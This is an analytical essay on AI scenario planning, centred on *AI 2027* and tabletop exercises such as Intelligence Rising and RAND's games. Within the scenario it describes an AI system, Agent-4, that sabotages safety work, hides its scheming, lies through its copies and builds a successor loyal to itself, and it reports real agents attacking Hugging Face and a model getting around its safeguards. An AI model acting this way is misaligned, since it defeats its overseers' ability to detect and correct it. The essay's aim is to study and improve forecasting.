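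The Government Office for Science also suggests that officials ask whether their proposals make some scenarios more likely, and that they work backwards from a future they want. Both exercises are sensible, but officials will first have to add the actors that the scenarios leave out.

### A vote in October 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented two companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, to avoid singling out real ones. By September 2027, OpenBrain depends on an AI system called Agent-4 for research and cybersecurity. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work that might restrain it, and wants to stop using the system. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

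A whistleblower then gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign allies demand a pause. The White House worries about Agent-4, job losses and OpenBrain's growing power. It considers replacing the chief executive, backs off when employees protest, and instead creates an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. An earlier decision makes this possible, because the White House can create the committee by expanding a defence contract from 2026.

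The same questions get very different answers in the two scenarios:

| | Take-Off | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to keep trusting the system? | Unspecified | OpenBrain's leaders, then the Oversight Committee |
| Why? | The race, and the system's skill at deception | The evidence is inconclusive, and a pause might give China the lead |
| What do they expect of others? | A rival with even a small lead could gain a permanent advantage | DeepCent will carry on, and a treaty is unlikely |
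| Who reacts to the memo? | Unspecified | The press, Congress, the White House and foreign governments |

By August, China has approached American diplomats about arms control and got nowhere. In October, people on the American side argue that China would not stop. In November, in the ending where the race continues, China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders reply, "Why stop when we are winning?" The American side now knows that China wants to stop, but continues anyway. In the two-developer game, the obstacle has changed from a low *p*, the chance that the other side pauses, to a high *T*, the reward for racing ahead while it does. Better inspections could help with a low *p*, but would do little about a high *T*.

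### Two endings, one committee

The story has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

Two members of the committee therefore have to vote differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the pressure and the fears were both present before the story split. A close vote is a believable place for a branch, but the story has little to help someone who hopes to influence a real committee understand what could change those two members' minds. To find out, a team could give ten people written roles and run the meeting several times.

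The better ending also depends on choices made after the vote. Agent-4's replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain's lead starts to shrink. The president uses emergency industrial powers to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders agree because they get a place in the merged project. If they had refused, the United States might have lost its lead, as opponents of the slowdown feared.

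Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and scrapped and rewrote the whole story many times. They then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful result. Because they chose that outcome in advance, the slowdown ending is weaker evidence of what people like its characters would do.

Both endings share everything up to the vote, including very fast progress, a single leading company and an AI system with aims of its own. The British scenarios vary the speed of progress but contain little about decisions. A planner could combine the two approaches by asking what the same companies and governments would choose in a slower British scenario, such as Slow Burn.

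### Agent-4 as an actor

Like the companies, Agent-4 has objectives, options and expectations. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats its rules as a profit-minded executive treats regulations. It does not try to escape from its data centre because it expects OpenBrain to keep trusting it and let it design the next system. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that a real system might try to escape, and that it might well hide its scheming successfully, in which case the memo and the vote would not happen.

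AI 2027 treats all the copies of Agent-4 as one actor, on the grounds that they have fewer internal factions than any human organisation. This was only partly true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some of which blocked one another's work. Agent-4 is far more capable than those agents, so their behaviour doesn't establish whether its copies would act as one.

The slowdown ending depends on separating Agent-4's copies. The committee cuts off their shared memory, and researchers put the same questions to isolated older versions of the system. Those versions can't coordinate their answers, so their lies contradict one another, which gives the researchers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4 becomes less powerful because its copies can no longer communicate, although each copy is as capable as before.

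A later scenario on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, has more AI actors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins in 2027 with a four-way race and has several AI systems compete with one another and with people.

### The exercises behind the story

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, according to its web edition. Players in these exercises take the roles of the US president, China's leaders, company executives and the AI systems, and respond to one another as the months pass in the scenario. A player in the role of a chief executive would probably realize that employees could protest against the executive's removal, which a writer working alone might forget.

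The introduction gives the number of exercises but does not match them to events in the story. Readers can't tell whether the 6–4 vote reflects how groups of players divided or is a convenient way to start two endings. A short log would solve this by recording, for each turning point, how many groups faced the choice, what they chose, and why the writers followed or ignored them.

### What the gradings measure

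In early 2026 the forecasters checked their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that rate, a change they expected to take 12 months would take about 18.

One of the lowest scores was for uplift, the amount by which AI tools speed up research. AI Futures Project explains in a reply to readers that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because it predated a METR study that found AI tools slowed programmers down. One of the graders says in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score is due more to this revision than to slow growth since then. The grader also says that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the forecast.

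Revenue depends on decisions by millions of customers, and AI progress depends on the work of thousands of researchers, so the gradings mostly test forecasts of trends. A forecaster could get every number right and still be wrong about what a president or committee would decide.

The pace can still change who makes the choices. The story begins in April 2025 and reaches the vote 30 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching the vote would take about 46 months, until February 2029, a month after the next US presidential inauguration. The president in the story would have left office, and the successor might have different advisers, different relations with China and no personal stake in the OpenBrain contract. A team that updates a scenario for slower progress should therefore check whether the same people would still be in their roles on the new dates.

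### Three decisions compared with events

There are too few predicted decisions to calculate a meaningful success rate, but three of them illustrate how one might judge such predictions.

In the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, the Defense Department begins contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026. The real department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, so the forecast was right about the relationship but more than a year late. In the web edition, the department is "scaling up" its contracts in late 2026. That is a different prediction, so anyone grading the scenario's decisions needs to work from a fixed text.

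The second is China's decision in mid-2026 to start nationalising its AI research, with the best researchers joining a collective led by DeepCent over the following year. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science still presented full nationalisation as one possibility for 2030. It also described China as the leader in open-weight systems, which are trained models published for others to download. A government gathering its AI secrets in one guarded place would have little reason to allow their release. The prediction looks doubtful but has not clearly failed, because the early steps could be secret and the story allows a year for the merger.

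The third is a choice that came up in reality before its date in the story. OpenBrain's leaders will not pause on circumstantial evidence while a rival is close behind. In September 2026 OpenAI paused much of its work after a model got around its safeguards, and Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn without any such incident. Real developers seem more willing to accept short pauses than OpenBrain's leaders. But OpenAI had direct evidence of what its model had done, and neither company believed it was about to hand over control of the future. The story could still be right about what executives would do with weaker evidence and more at stake.

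Kokotajlo had a clearer success with an earlier scenario. In August 2021 he predicted that the United States would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, which it did in October 2022. Most of the successes that AI Futures Project lists from that scenario concern technology and spending, and the group acknowledges that he got many things wrong.

### Intelligence Rising

In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, players act as states, chiefly the United States and China, and as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In one version of the rules, each team can spend research talent every turn and take two actions using resources such as money or diplomatic influence. A facilitator decides what happens. The board lists research papers and products, and unlocking a paper makes new products available. The teams therefore develop AI step by step, and each is affected by what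 the others build.

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

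AI systems mostly appear in these games as technologies that a team has developed. They can transform the economy or cause a disaster, but they do not bargain with the teams. In the previous section's terms, they are driving forces and instruments. This works well for studying how companies and governments race, but less well for studying how an AI system would respond to monitoring, because that requires someone to play the system and have reasons to hide its aims.

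The results are also facilitators' impressions. People who have run a game many times will notice patterns that a single player would miss, but they may remember dramatic betrayals better than treaties that held. Counting how many agreements the players made and broke, and recording who broke them, would give scenario writers firmer evidence.

### Exercises inside one government

*"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has held hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

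In one series of exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the government's most senior security officials. They face a sudden crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff papers set out possible responses, and the players recommend one to the president. RAND has published the results of four runs of one such crisis, called Robot Insurgency.

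Intelligence Rising represents each government as a single team, whereas RAND's exercise has players take roles within one government. Those players may discover that the defence secretary and the secretary of state want different things, which a game with one "United States" team can easily hide. But a turning point also depends on how other governments respond to the players' recommendation. To learn how China would react, a scenario team could give the recommendation to a second group playing Chinese officials, then return their response to the first group. The options in the staff papers also matter, because players who receive three will probably choose one of them, and the best option may not be included.

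### Shared assumptions and the effect of the rules

People who join AI exercises often know the same literature as the people who design them. *AI 2027*, Inference Magazine's review of the scenario of the same name, considers the scenario's writers well qualified to forecast AI capabilities, but also says their work can be read as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI labs' "intellectual milieu". If all the participants already expect a race with China, a team may learn little more from 25 exercises than from one.

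Kokotajlo and colleagues consulted dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens more in technical work. They also invited people to write competing scenarios and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes. Both steps help, but critics who think the subject is misconceived may still be reluctant to spend weeks writing one, so a team should recruit some of them directly and give them important roles.

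Ideas can also pass from one published scenario to another. In both *AI 2027* and Take-Off, companies pay people to record themselves doing tasks that AI systems find difficult, the United States gives its Five Eyes allies limited access to its best systems, and officials fear that a small lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. Given these similarities, Take-Off probably drew on *AI 2027*. Such borrowing is fine, but a reader who treats the two scenarios as independent support for the same future would be counting some ideas twice.

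A game's rules can produce a recurring result even when the players disagree. If a government in Intelligence Rising had two actions per turn and needed one of them to maintain a treaty, the treaty would use up half of its actions. Real diplomats can negotiate while the rest of the government does other work. Players might abandon treaties in game after game because of the action limit, and facilitators might conclude that governments do not keep their word.

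A designer can answer that every exercise needs limits and that real officials are short of time too. Players also reached agreements often, which shows that the rules did not force them to fight. Designers can settle the question by changing one rule at a time. If treaties hold once negotiation no longer uses up actions, that rule was responsible for their collapse, but if they still collapse, the designer can look for the cause in the players' aims or their distrust.

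### One vivid story and its readers

Because every step in *AI 2027* seems reasonable, readers can mistakenly judge the whole story likely. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland defends the detail, saying the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely. The scenario's decisions about military contracts and Chinese nationalisation support him, since nobody could have checked a vaguer prediction that "governments will take more interest in AI".

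This defence works for readers who keep the odds in mind, but some did not. In November 2025 AI Futures Project added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that at publication 2027 had been the writers' most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A title with one date in it was bound to obscure the chance that AGI would arrive in another year or never. If a forecaster gives 2027 a probability of 20% and no other year more than 15%, 2027 is the most likely year, but that chance is still 80%.

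A published scenario can also affect the people it describes. In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance worried that China might not pause as well. He may have thought so before he read the scenario, but it had reached someone close to the decisions it depicts.

A story about a race, such as *AI 2027*, could make officials either more or less willing to pause. In the game between two developers, pausing is worthwhile if the other side is at least 57% likely to pause. An official who puts that chance at 60% would therefore pause. If the story lowers her estimate to 50%, she will continue. But the story might also convince her that a race could end with AI systems in control. If that lowers her payoff from a race from 4 to 2, the threshold falls to 40%, and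 she would pause even at 50%. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger among the officials who have read *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project replies that its goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is not a recommendation. But it also hopes to start a conversation about how to steer towards better futures, and if that succeeds, the forecast will be wrong. Writers can reduce this conflict by making conditional predictions, such as what the White House would do if China offered inspections. They can also describe a negotiated pause in as much detail as a race, so that officials have a comparable account of how a pause might work. That account would include who proposes the pause, how each side checks the other, and what happens after the first accusation of cheating.
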